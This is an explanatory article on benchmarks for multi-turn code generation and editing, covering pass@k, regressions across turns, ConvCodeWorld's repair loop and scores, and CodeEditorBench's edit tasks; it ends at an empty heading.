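# Benchmarks for multi-turn code generation and code editing

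## Why one prompt and one test run are not enough

A code generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a procedure for scoring the programs a language model writes for them. Most of these benchmarks measure one-shot generation, in which the model gets one complete request and software tests its single answer. In much real programming, however, a developer reads the first version, reports an error, adds a requirement or withdraws an old one, and expects the rest of the program to keep working. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks for this kind of revision, in which a model repairs a program from feedback, edits existing code, or carries out a series of requests on the same program. Many of them divide the work into turns, each consisting of one user message and the model's full response. The most important requirement across turns is context preservation, which means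 carrying out a new request while keeping all working behaviour and every earlier requirement that still holds.

### How a one-shot benchmark works

The classic example is HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021 along with Codex, a model trained on public code from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because that training data already included solutions to many published exercises (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). Each problem has a function signature, a short description of what the function should do (usually with an example call or two), a reference solution, and on average 7.7 unit tests, each of which calls the function with a particular input and checks the result. One of the easiest problems is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns it with one added to each, which takes a single line of code.

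The model receives the signature and the description but not the tests. It writes the body of the function, and the benchmark's software runs the result in a sealed environment against the hidden tests. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Earlier evaluations often compared an answer's text with that of a reference solution, using overlap scores such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation. But two programs can look quite different and behave identically, and Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, a problem that running the code avoids.

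The usual summary score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated answer passes all tests. It belongs to a family, pass@k, which gives the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Because models answer with some randomness, Chen and colleagues generated *n* answers per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this estimate over all problems:

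$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* answers drawn from the *n* are all wrong. For *k* = 1, the expression reduces to *c*/*n*, so a problem with 50 passing answers out of 200 contributes 0.25. The largest Codex model reached a pass@1 of 28.8%, while GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none of the problems. With 100 answers per problem, Codex had at least one correct answer for 70.2% of the problems.

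Chen and colleagues knew that programmers work by trial and correction, and they offered repeated sampling as an approximation. The approximation is loose because the hundred answers are independent draws from the same unchanging prompt, so the model gets no error messages and can't build on earlier answers. A one-shot test also can't show whether a model breaks working code, since the model starts from an empty function body. A high pass@1 is good evidence that a model can turn a clear, complete description into a working function, but not that the function will still work after the model edits it for a later request.

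### Three requests for one function

A small invented example shows the gap. A shop wants a Python function, `order_total`, that adds up the prices in an order. The first request specifies that an empty order costs 0. The second adds input validation: a negative price must raise an error. The third adds a discount rule, 10% off any order of 100 or more. After the second request the model has written this, which is correct:

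```python
def order_total(prices):
    for p in prices:
        if p < 0:
            raise ValueError("negative price")
    return sum(prices)
```

After the third request it returns this:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    if min(prices) < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative price")
    total = sum(prices)
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

The discount works, but the model has also replaced the validation loop with a call to `min`, which raises an error in Python when the list is empty. An empty order, which used to cost 0, now crashes the program.

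| Test | Request it comes from | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[10, 5]` gives 15 | first | pass | pass |
| `[]` gives 0 | first | pass | **fail** |
| `[10, -5]` raises an error | second | pass | pass |
| `[60, 60]` gives 108 | third | not yet required | pass |

A benchmark that ran only the tests for the newest request would score all three turns as successes. Only cumulative tests, which run after each turn and cover every requirement still in force, reveal the failure. If the first request's tests had included one that expected `[60, 60]` to give 120, that test would have to be removed once the discount rule was added, because a correct program would now fail it. Writing cumulative tests therefore requires tracking which old requirements each new request has replaced, which is much of the work in building a multi-turn benchmark.

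A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Software engineers have long checked for regressions by rerunning old tests after every change, which is called regression testing. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, applied the idea to conversations with models, arguing that a model can appear to succeed at one turn while silently breaking what it built earlier. Across the six models they tested, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some working behaviour over eight turns. Those models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now old, but newer models have the same problem. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested twelve frontier models of late 2026 and found that 11.4% of requirements that had already passed failed at a later check. The two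 figures cannot show a trend because the first counts whole tasks and the second counts single requirements.

### Four failures under one name

People often say that a model has "lost the context" to describe at least four different failures in long coding sessions, and these failures need different tests.

A model may fail to apply an earlier requirement to new code. Suppose the shop's second request had required every function in the file, present or future, to reject negative prices, and a later request asked for a refund function. If the new function lacks this check, the model has missed the requirement without breaking anything that used to work. To catch this, a benchmark needs tests that apply old requirements to new features.

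The crash on an empty order is a regression, because a later edit broke code that had met the requirement. This can happen even when the model's input includes the full conversation, since the new code may still conflict with the old. Rerunning the old tests is enough to expose the regression.

Stale behaviour is behaviour left in the code after a later request has replaced or withdrawn it. Suppose a shop replaces its 10% discount with free delivery, but the function still takes 10% off. Rerunning all the old tests would reward the wrong program, because the outdated discount test still passes. The benchmark has to remove that test and add one that confirms the discount is gone.

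Finally, a model can over-edit, which means changing code that the request did not require it to change, and the result can still pass every test. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function with a one-line bug. Changing that line makes the function pass all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding checks and conversions that no test required, and its version passed the same five tests. Only comparing the old code with the new can reveal this. Needless edits make more work for reviewers, and each one could break something the tests do not cover. In the price function, the switch from a loop to `min` was a needless edit, and it caused the regression.

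How common each type of failure appears depends on what the tests check. Ma and colleagues had four annotators label 384 failed answers, and the annotators attributed 55.7% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements and only 21.1% to context loss. This is decent evidence that context loss is not the main cause of failure. But the tests in that study covered only the behaviour requested in the first turn, so at most turns an answer could ignore the newest request and still pass. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCode-Bench*, tested old and new requirements together and attributed 87 to 90% of failed turns to a missed requirement, far more than to regression or stale behaviour. The two results are compatible, since missed requests make up most of the failures once a benchmark also tests for them.

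### What developers' sessions look like

This matters because developers often send more than one request. The best evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a growing public collection of logs from coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit a project through tools. The logs come from open-source developers who had installed a tool that records each session and links it to the code they finally saved. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts. That is about 13 prompts per session, though a few very long sessions may pull the average up.

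Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts by how the user reacted to the agent's previous work. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after about 46% of prompts. The figure rises to 50.2% when it includes the times users interrupted the agent mid-task. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Developers committed (saved to the project's history) 59.4% of all the code that agents produced.

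The half of prompts without pushback is at least as interesting for benchmark design. Under the sorting rules, it includes ordinary next steps, such as requests to add a login page or write unit tests for what the agent has just built. These requests add new requirements to working code, which is when regressions arise, so the pushback rate understates how much of the work is revision. Outright changes of goal are rarer. Baumann and colleagues also sorted whole sessions by how the user behaved, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the details of how the agent pursues it. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code and 8.0% of the rest.

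The numbers have several limitations. The developers chose to publish their sessions, so they are early adopters who work in the open, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool. The data leaves out sessions whose output the developer threw away entirely. The labels are also rough. On 100 prompts that humans had also labelled, the model agreed with them 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. The figures have also changed since the first release, in April 2026, when 44.3% of agent code survived. Still, the errors would have to be very large for these sessions to actually be one-shot use.

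### The first interactive benchmarks

Researchers had begun to move away from the single prompt by June 2023, when Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) presented *InterCode*, what they called the first standard coding benchmark designed from the start around an interactive environment. They took existing one-shot tasks in Bash (the command language of Unix systems), SQL (the query language of databases) and Python, and put the model in a loop where it issues a command, the environment runs it, and the output or error message goes into the model's next prompt. On the SQL tasks, GPT-4 solved 9.1% with a single attempt and 73.7% with up to ten. On Bash the gain was smaller, from 34.0% to 48.5%. The models used the extra turns partly to fix errors and partly to find out what the database or file system contained, so the SQL gain reflects both. The loop also ended as soon as an answer was correct,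 so the model didn't have to judge when it was done.

In September 2023, *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 586 problems that a weaker model could not finish within two turns. Of these, 136 were coding problems from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. Models could run Python code between attempts, and in some runs GPT-4 played a user who commented on their work. Each extra turn with tools added 1 to 8 percentage points to the success rate, and the simulated comments added 2 to 17. The more lasting result is that a one-turn score cannot be relied on to predict which model will do better over several turns. With one turn, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 26.4% of the problems and the smaller Claude Instant solved 12.1%, but with five turns Claude 2 solved 39.9% and Claude Instant 45.9%.

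In both benchmarks, though, the request stays fixed. The model gets repeated attempts at the same task, and the same correctness check applies to each one. InterCode and MINT showed that feedback helps and that models differ in how well they use it. Neither could produce the crash on the empty order, because neither includes a follow-up request like the one for a discount.

### Three questions for any benchmark

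Benchmarks that go by the name "multi-turn" or "editing" measure quite different things, and three questions sort them out.

If every turn has the same specification, a benchmark measures how well a model repairs code that does not yet meet it. Such a benchmark cannot test for stale behaviour, which is behaviour left over from a request that a later one replaced, because the requirements never change.

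Some benchmarks give the model a program that someone else wrote, or reset the project to a correct reference solution before each turn. Models are easier to compare this way because they all start from the same code. But the model doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its own earlier choices, such as an awkward data format picked at the first turn that makes the fifth request hard to carry out.

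*Is old behaviour tested again?* Shen and colleagues point out that tests confined to the current turn miss regressions against requirements that still apply. Even if a benchmark changes the requirements and has the model work on its own code, without cumulative tests it can give full marks to the third version of the price function despite its regression.

A benchmark score is weak evidence of context preservation unless the answer to all three questions is yes, and two of the best-known benchmarks do not meet this standard. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise its own program over several turns but keeps the problem description the same throughout. *CodeEditorBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) supplies code to edit, sometimes for a changed requirement, but gives the model only one turn.

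## ConvCodeWorld: repairing one program from feedback

ConvCodeWorld takes a one-shot coding test and lets the model keep trying. Han and colleagues built it on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that each ask for one function, often one that uses several software libraries. For example, one problem asks for a function that reads a message from a network connection and sends it on by email. When ConvCodeWorld came out in 2024, the best one-shot score on these problems was only 51.1%. Each problem has 5.6 tests on average, which together exercise 99% of the branches (alternative paths through the code).

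### The repair loop

The model first gets the problem description and writes a function, as in any one-shot test. The benchmark's software then compiles the function. Depending on the setting, it also runs tests and has a second language model comment on the code. All of this goes back to the first model, which writes a new version, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. One step of the loop is

$$C_{t+1} = M(x;\ C_t;\ \Omega_t)$$

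where *M* is the model, *x* is the problem description, *C<sub>t</sub>* is the current code and Ω*<sub>t</sub>* is the feedback on that code. The description has no subscript because it never changes.

When the model revises its code, its input includes the latest version and the feedback on it, but no earlier versions or feedback. Suppose the feedback on the first attempt points out a crash, the second attempt fixes it, and the new feedback points out a wrong result. When the model writes its third attempt, it has the second version and the feedback about the wrong result, but no record of the crash or of why the code now guards against it. An ordinary chat with a coding assistant usually keeps earlier messages in the model's input. Because ConvCodeWorld doesn't, it can't test whether a model loses track of a long conversation.

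### Three types of feedback, nine combinations

Compiler feedback is always present. It reports syntax and type errors, which are mistakes that software can find without running the program.

Execution feedback consists of the error messages from running tests. A model may get none, the results of the first three tests (about half of what a typical problem has), or the results of all of them. With all tests, the model gets feedback from the same tests that decide its score.

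Verbal feedback is a comment that GPT-4o writes while playing a user, either a novice or an expert. The novice mostly repeats the error messages and may add a guess about the cause. The expert compares the model's code with the reference solution and explains what to change. Han and colleagues showed GPT-4o sample comments on a function that sorts a list in the wrong direction. In the novice sample, the user pastes in the failed test and remarks that the list seems to be in descending order. In the expert sample, the user identifies the comparison to reverse and adds that Python's built-in sorting function would be simpler and faster.

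ConvCodeWorld has nine combinations of feedback, made from one compiler option, three execution options and three verbal options (none, novice or expert). InterCode covers one of these combinations and MINT covers three.

The simulated novice can be wrong, as real novices can. In one run on the email problem, GPT-4's function asked for an address and password at the keyboard, but the test environment blocked keyboard input. The simulated novice repeated the error and wrongly attributed it to the network connection. GPT-4 then returned the program unchanged.

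### Scoring speed and coverage

ConvCodeWorld has two summary scores, both borrowed from research on search engines. Let *k<sub>i</sub>* be the number of the attempt at which the model first passes all tests for problem *i*. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/*k<sub>i</sub>* over all *N* problems, with 0 for any problem the model never solves:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{problems solved at any attempt}}{N}$$

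MRR rewards speed and Recall rewards eventual success, so they can rank two models in opposite orders:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | MRR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | attempt 1 | attempt 3 | never | (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.44 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Second model | attempt 4 | attempt 4 | attempt 4 | (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.25 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

The paper defines *k* as the turn at which correct code appears but calls the first answer "turn 0", and 1/0 has no value. The published data settle how the counting works. Han, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *ConvCodeWorld & ConvCodeBench*, the project's code repository, list the pass@1 of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, a small open model, after every revision. With expert comments, 35.2% of its first answers were correct, then 60.0% after one revision, 68.4% after two and 74.4% after three. Counting the first answer as attempt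 1 gives

$$35.2 + \frac{24.8}{2} + \frac{8.4}{3} + \frac{6.0}{4} + \dots \approx 53.2$$

which matches the published MRR of 53.3 up to rounding. Counting the first revision as attempt 1 would give more than 60. A full run therefore has eleven attempts, the first answer and ten revisions.

MRR also depends heavily on one-shot ability, because a correct first answer earns a full point while a correct first revision earns only half. With expert comments, GPT-4o had an MRR of 63.3, of which 50.8 points came from its first answers. Since MRR mixes one-shot and repair ability, Recall read alongside the one-shot score is a better measure of how well a model repairs code.

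### What the 2024 models did with feedback

The main results cover 17 models, all of them now old. Two of them show the pattern across the nine combinations. Each cell gives Recall in percent, first for GPT-4 and then for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whose one-shot scores were 46.0 and 35.2:

| | No comments | Novice comments | Expert comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 46.0 / 35.2 | 46.0 / 35.2 | 89.7 / 82.8 |
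| Compiler and first three tests | 60.3 / 37.7 | 61.9 / 43.3 | 91.1 / 82.5 |
| Compiler and all tests | 70.5 / 37.5 | 72.5 / 48.2 | 92.5 / 83.1 |

Compiler feedback alone raised no model's Recall by more than 0.4 percentage points, because the models already wrote code that compiled. Adding novice feedback didn't help either, since the novice had no errors to report. Two of the nine feedback combinations are therefore effectively one-shot tests. They still serve as a control, showing that extra attempts without new information didn't help the models, at least with randomness turned off, as it was in these experiments.

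With results from all the tests but no comments, GPT-4 solved another 24.5% of the problems and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B another 2.3%. Adding the novice's comments, which described the same errors in words, raised Recall by a further 10.7 points for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 2.0 points for GPT-4. Han and colleagues concluded that the stronger models can work out a fix from raw error messages, while many weaker ones need an explanation. GPT-4o wrote the novice's comments, so part of the smaller model's gain may come from GPT-4o's better guesses about what caused the errors.

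Expert comments nearly closed the gap. With them, all 17 models had a higher Recall than GPT-4o's one-shot score of 50.8%, including the weakest, CodeLlama-7B, at 61.7%, though this compares eleven attempts with hints to one attempt without. When both models got expert comments and no tests, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 82.8% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 82.3%, a difference well within sampling error for 1,140 problems. The smaller model fell far behind when nobody explained the fix and it had to find it from test results, which is arguably the more useful skill for a model that works alone.

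The most quoted result is a trade-off between MRR and Recall. With expert comments and all tests, GPT-4o had the higher MRR (65.3 against 64.8), but GPT-4 solved more problems in the end (92.5% against 86.2%). GPT-4o's higher MRR is little evidence of better repair, because it started 4.8 points ahead on first answers and finished only 0.5 ahead on MRR. GPT-4 therefore gained more from revision on both measures.

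Han and colleagues also argue that training on one type of feedback can weaken a model's use of others. Their evidence is ReflectionCoder, a pair of models trained from DeepSeek-Coder on repairs with full test results and novice-style explanations. With that same feedback, the smaller ReflectionCoder beat its parent model by 2.2 points of Recall, but it already led by 2.2 points on first answers, so the training seems to have added no repair skill even with this feedback. With expert comments alone, the smaller version scored 3.7 points below its parent and the larger one 4.0 points below. The losses are big enough to take seriously, but they come from two models made with one training recipe.

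A few models solved fewer problems when they got more feedback. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat solved 75.9% of the problems with expert comments alone, 61.8% when it also got the first three test results, and 57.1% when it got all of them. CodeLlama-7B fell from 61.7% to 53.9% with the first three results and 55.2% with all of them. These drops are too large to be noise. Han and colleagues suggest that several kinds of feedback at once distract smaller models, and the larger Qwen1.5-72B-Chat did improve with the same additions. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.8 points when it got all the test results along with the expert comments. The experiments don't isolate the cause, and long error messages that take up much of the input might also explain the drops.

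### Results on later models

The newest models in these results, from early 2025, are two open models that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. The larger is a version of Llama-3.3-70B. With all tests and no comments, it solved 72.7% of the problems, against 67.7% for the original Llama. With expert comments alone, it solved 82.0%, against 84.6% for the original. Reasoning training apparently helped the model diagnose errors itself but made it slightly worse at following someone else's diagnosis. The smaller model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, did not show the same loss of Recall, so this may be particular to the Llama model.

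Current models would probably get similar high scores in the expert-feedback settings, where GPT-4 had already passed 90% in 2024. Scores have more room to rise in the settings that provide only test results.

*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applied MRR and Recall to later models on harder tasks. In each of its 102 tasks, a model must implement a method from a published research paper inside the paper's existing code. A simulated expert gives up to ten rounds of feedback at one of five levels of detail, the highest of which includes the correct code. GPT-5's Recall rose from 29.4% without feedback to 71.6% at the highest level, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 10.8% to 70.6%.

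The top level is a useful addition because it shows the most that hints can achieve. GPT-5 left more than a quarter of the tasks unsolved even with the correct code in its input, so fitting a known fix into an existing project was a separate obstacle. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may well have less trouble with this.

### ConvCodeBench: replaying a weak model's mistakes

Every live run of ConvCodeWorld with comments requires GPT-4o to respond to whatever the model has just written. For CodeLlama-7B, which needed the most comments, this cost $215, still far less than the roughly $14,800 that Han and colleagues estimated for human commenters. To remove the cost altogether, they made a second benchmark, ConvCodeBench, from saved logs of CodeLlama-7B's runs. At each turn the model under test gets CodeLlama's code and the saved feedback on it, and writes a repaired version:

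$$C_{t+1} = M(x;\ \bar{C}_t;\ \bar{\Omega}_t)$$

The bars mark what comes from the logs. Since no turn depends on the model's previous answer, the benchmark can run all ten turns at once. It covers the five settings in which comments affected, or could have affected, CodeLlama's logs. It leaves out the settings without comments, which cost nothing extra to run live, and the one with feedback from only a compiler and a novice.

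Han and colleagues chose CodeLlama because they expected the weakest model's logs to work best, since its code still needs repair after many turns. They checked this by making a version from GPT-4's logs. GPT-4 solved about 90% of the problems with expert comments, so by the later turns most of the code in its logs was already correct, and a model could score by leaving it alone. In the setting with expert comments alone, the Recall of all 16 other models was between 91.2% and 92.2%, and their ranking was almost unrelated to their ranking in the live benchmark.

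With CodeLlama's logs, the live and replayed rankings agree well. Their Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.82 and 0.99 depending on the setting and the score. MRR agreed better than Recall. But the models ranged from CodeLlama-13B to GPT-4o, and almost any sensible coding test would put those two in the right order. The harder job is to order models of similar strength, and here the replay failed on one of the benchmark's own main findings. These are the Recall scores with expert comments and all tests:

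| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live (ConvCodeWorld) | 92.5 | 88.5 | 86.2 |
| Replayed (ConvCodeBench) | 83.1 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

GPT-4's clear lead in the live benchmark disappears, and the order reverses.

One likely reason is that the two versions measure different skills. In a live run, a model has to fix its own mistakes, including any misreading of the problem that it carries from one attempt to the next. In the replay, each turn starts from CodeLlama's code, so the model fixes CodeLlama's mistakes instead. Ten turns are therefore ten separate single-step repairs, and Recall counts a problem as solved if any one of them works. ConvCodeBench is good enough for a cheap, rough ranking, but it provides little evidence of whether a model can recover from its own bad start.

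### How much of the answer the expert gives away

GPT-4o, which simulates the expert, is given the reference solution, so its comments might reveal the answer. Its instructions forbid leaking the solution, writing updated code, or revealing that it has access to a solution. Han and colleagues checked in two ways whether it followed these instructions.

For one check, they searched the comments for mentions of the "ground truth code", the instructions' name for the reference solution. GPT-4 mentioned it in 51.1% of its comments, GPT-4 Turbo in 31.4% and GPT-4o in 2.5%, so they chose GPT-4o to write the comments. Almost none of the comments contained a full rewritten program.

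The other check compared one revision after an expert comment with one revision after the model had simply received the reference solution:

| Share of problems solved (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 46.0 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| One revision after an expert comment | 70.0 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| One revision after receiving the reference solution | 97.9 | 88.2 | 79.7 |

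The expert comments helped much less than the solution itself, so they can't usually be copies of it. Han and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not come from exposure to the correct code, but neither check supports that. The phrase search finds comments that mention the reference solution, but a comment can include code from the solution without mentioning it. Their example of an acceptable comment, about a function that creates a ZIP archive, gives the corrected library call with all its arguments. The second check, the comparison with the full solution, doesn't rule out partial leakage. For GPT-4o, a single comment produced about 60% of the gain that came from the full solution.

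Another published example shows a subtler leak. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had written a function that draws random points on a chart. The expert comment called the code functional but advised generating the x and y coordinates separately, supposedly for readability, and the model did so. With a fixed random seed, which makes a program draw the same "random" numbers every time, the two versions produce different points. A test that checks exact coordinates would accept only one version, and a reviewer without the reference solution would have had no reason to prefer either.

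Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in *When Benchmarks Talk*, which also used a simulated user with access to the solution. They cut each problem description to one sentence, so the model had to learn the details from up to five rounds of feedback. On problems from the APPS collection, ten models passed an average of 33.5% of tests in one attempt with the full description. Starting from the one-sentence summary, they passed 3.4% when they could only criticise their own work, and 42.8% when the user pointed to faulty lines and suggested replacements. Because this last score is higher than the score with the full description, the feedback must have helped with the solution as well as the requirements.

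The expert settings are still useful, because senior programmers often review code when they already know how it should work, and following a good review is a real skill. But two human raters who compared the simulated comments with messages from real ChatGPT users judged 55% of the simulated ones helpful, against 35% of the real ones. They thought 25% of the simulated comments sounded like a human expert, against 30% of the real ones. Expert-setting scores are best read as an optimistic estimate of what a model can do with an unusually well-informed reviewer. The settings that provide only test results avoid this problem.

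### Repairs that come undone

MRR and Recall both depend only on the attempts up to the first success. If a model passes every test on its second attempt and breaks the function on its third, it still earns 1/2 for MRR and full credit for Recall.

The turn-by-turn data for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B suggest that the model sometimes breaks a program that was already correct. With all tests and novice comments, it solved 48.2% of the problems at some point, but only 47.7% of its final programs were correct. The model therefore solved and then broke about six problems, unless a few of the tests give varying results on the same code. This hardly changes the scores, as one would expect when the requirements stay the same and the model has little reason to change a working program.

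Losses are easier to see with a score that counts individual tests, because a program that was never fully correct can still get worse. Pan and colleagues used such a score and found that feedback sometimes did harm. When the simulated user suggested changes to particular lines, the stronger models were more likely to return a worse program if the user had correctly judged whether the code worked than if the user had misjudged it. A user who wrongly approves a faulty program gives the model little reason to change it, so the model is less likely to make it worse.

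ConvCodeWorld runs the full set of tests on every version, so the data needed to count such losses exist. But it never adds a new request that could break working code. Skill at repair does not seem to remove that risk. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) reports a small experiment in which the coding agent Aider could retry after seeing its test results. With the whole request given at once, a single retry brought most models above 90% on a combined measure of correctness and security. Every model scored lower when the request grew over several turns, even with the same kind of test feedback and up to three retries.

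## CodeEditorBench: changing code that is already given

CodeEditorBench gives the model someone else's program and one turn to change it, whereas in ConvCodeWorld the model revises only code it wrote itself. Guo and colleagues released CodeEditorBench in April 2024 and presented it the next year at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. It has 7,961 tasks in C++, Java and Python, with 8 to 446 tests per task and an average of 44. In many tasks the given program already works, so the tests can show whether the model's edit broke it.

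### Four kinds of edit

In the debug task, the model fixes bugs in a program. In the translate task, it rewrites a working program in another programming language. In the polish task, it makes a working program run faster or use less memory without changing what the program does. In the requirement switch task, it modifies a program that solves one problem so that it solves a related one.

Each task has a formal pass condition. Let *c* be the given program and *c\** the model's version, and let *c*(*x*) and *c\**(*x*) be their outputs for input *x*. The tests are a set *R* of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the correct output for *x*.

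| Task | Given program | The answer passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | has one to four bugs | *c\**(*x*) = *y* for every test in *R* |
| Translate | passes every test in *R* | *c\** is in the target language and *c\**(*x*) = *y* for every test in *R* |
| Polish | passes every test in *R* | *c\**(*x*) = *y* for every test in *R*, and *c\** uses less time or less memory than *c* |
| Requirement switch | solves problem *a* | *c\**(*x*) = *y* for every test of problem *b* |

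The translate and polish tasks use the same tests before and after the edit, so both check that the edit preserves the code's existing behaviour. The requirement switch task uses none of the old tests.

In all four tasks, the prompt contains a fixed instruction, the code, and an example input with its correct output, but no description of the problem the code solves.

### Where the programs, tests and bugs come from

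The programs come from LeetCode, a website of interview-style coding exercises, and from four research datasets (CodeContests, CodeXGLUE, CodeNet and TACO). Guo and colleagues left out programs longer than 800 lines or about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The token limit is much stricter, since 1,000 tokens is roughly a hundred lines of code.

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 and two other language models propose more inputs for problems that had fewer than eight tests or no tests for edge cases. They didn't trust the models to work out the correct outputs, so they got the outputs by running a known solution on each input.

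CodeEditorBench creates its debug tasks by having a language model insert errors into correct programs. The errors belong to 14 types, most of them taken from an earlier benchmark, DebugBench. Half the types are syntax errors, such as an unclosed bracket or a missing colon. Only three types concern a program's logic: faulty conditions, faulty operations and misused variables. A compiler or code editor would immediately flag many of the others, so the debug score is weak evidence of how well a model diagnoses a program that runs but does the wrong thing.

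### A new requirement given by one example

Requirement switch uses two kinds of problem pairs. "Strong" pairs are problems that LeetCode lists as similar. To make "weak" pairs, Guo and colleagues grouped problems that shared at least four topic tags. They then used BERT, an older language model, to compare the problem descriptions, and set a similarity threshold of 0.92.

Two problems on the same topic can still need quite different programs. In one sample pair, the original problem is to find the smallest difference between two values in a binary search tree, a data structure that keeps its values in order, and the new problem is to list all the values from two such trees. A solution can reuse the code that walks through a tree, but little else.

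The model also has to infer the new problem from an example, because the prompt doesn't describe it in any other way. In one published prompt, the given program returns 19 for the list [8, 5, 2, 7, 9], and the new program must return 15 for the list [1, 4, 3, 7, 4, 5] and *k* = 3. The second example comes from a LeetCode problem about stretches of the list that include position *k*, counting from 0. The program must multiply each stretch's smallest value by its length and return the largest product. Here the best stretch is 4, 3, 7, 4, 5, which gives 3 × 5 = 15. Adding the values through position 3 also gives 15, so a model that chose this simpler rule would satisfy the prompt but fail the hidden tests.

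That example comes from the few-shot version of the benchmark, which gives the model three solved examples before the real task. The solution printed with it is wrong. It was written for a third problem, and for a list of six numbers it can never return more than 6. Even so, all 19 models in the study did better at requirement switch with solved examples than without them (zero-shot), and Gemini Ultra's score rose from 4.1% to 15.2%. The examples may have helped simply by showing that the answer can be a new function, since the printed solution keeps almost none of the given code.

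### The Plus set and leaked solutions

All these problems are public, so a model may have been trained on the correct programs and could then repair an inserted bug by reproducing the original program. To reduce this risk, Guo and colleagues removed older material from the full set, CodeEditorBench_Primary, and called the remaining set CodeEditorBench_Plus.

On the debug task, every model scored lower on Plus than on Primary. GPT-4 fell from 49.3% to 31.6% with zero-shot prompts, and DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct fell from 48.7% to 27.5%. Guo and colleagues took gaps of this size as a sign that solutions in Primary had leaked into training data, and they based their analysis on Plus.

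The translate scores do not fit the otherwise plausible explanation of leakage. Eight of the 19 models did better at translation on Plus than on Primary, the opposite of what leaked solutions would cause. OctoCoder, an open model, rose from 22.3% on Primary to 39.2% on Plus.

The filter also seems to have changed the mix of problems. WizardCoder-33B solved 48.7% of the debug tasks in Primary and 27.4% of those in Plus. This drop means that the filter removed at least 29% of the debug tasks, a minimum that assumes the model had solved every removed task. But the debug file in the data that Guo and colleagues published shrinks by only 3%, from 159 to 154 megabytes. The removed tasks therefore had much less data on average than the rest, probably because their tests were shorter, and they may have been easier.

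Requirement switch has no such protection, since its Primary and Plus scores are identical. The 2024 filter also cannot protect against leaks into models trained later, whose training data may include the entire Plus set.

### OptScore: measuring an optimisation

Debug, translate and requirement switch use pass@1, based on one answer with randomness turned off. Polish has its own measure, OptScore, which rewards savings in time and memory. Let *T* and *M* be the original program's average running time and memory use over 20 runs, and *T\** and *M\** the same averages for the model's version over two runs. If the new version passes all tests and improves on at least one of the two, its score is

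$$\text{OptScore} = \max\left(\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{T - T^*}{T} + \frac{M - M^*}{M}\right),\ 0\right)$$

Otherwise the score is 0. Suppose a model cuts running time from 100 to 80 milliseconds but raises memory use from 50 to 55 megabytes. The time saving is 0.20 and the memory saving is −0.10, so OptScore is (0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.05. If memory use had risen to 65 megabytes, the average would have been negative and the score 0, but the answer would still have passed because it ran faster.

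A model's polish score is its average OptScore over all tasks, including those it failed. A low score can therefore mean that the model broke many programs, that it made small improvements, or that the programs had little room for improvement. Newer optimisation benchmarks account for the last possibility by adding a target. *RLPF* (2026), a method for training models to write faster code, uses PerfCodeBench, a benchmark that compares each answer with both a baseline and an expert's version.

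The scores are also so low that measurement noise matters. With zero-shot prompts, OpenCodeInterpreter-33B had the highest average, 6.02%, and GPT-4 had 1.12%. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, which repaired only half as many programs as GPT-4 in the debug task, scored 1.47% on polish, possibly because some models often returned the code unchanged. An exact copy will run slightly faster than the original in some measurements and slightly slower in others. OptScore turns negative results into 0, so the slower runs don't cancel out the faster ones. If running times varied by about 7% from run to run and memory use stayed the same, a model that copied every program would average about 1%.

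### How win rate can mislead

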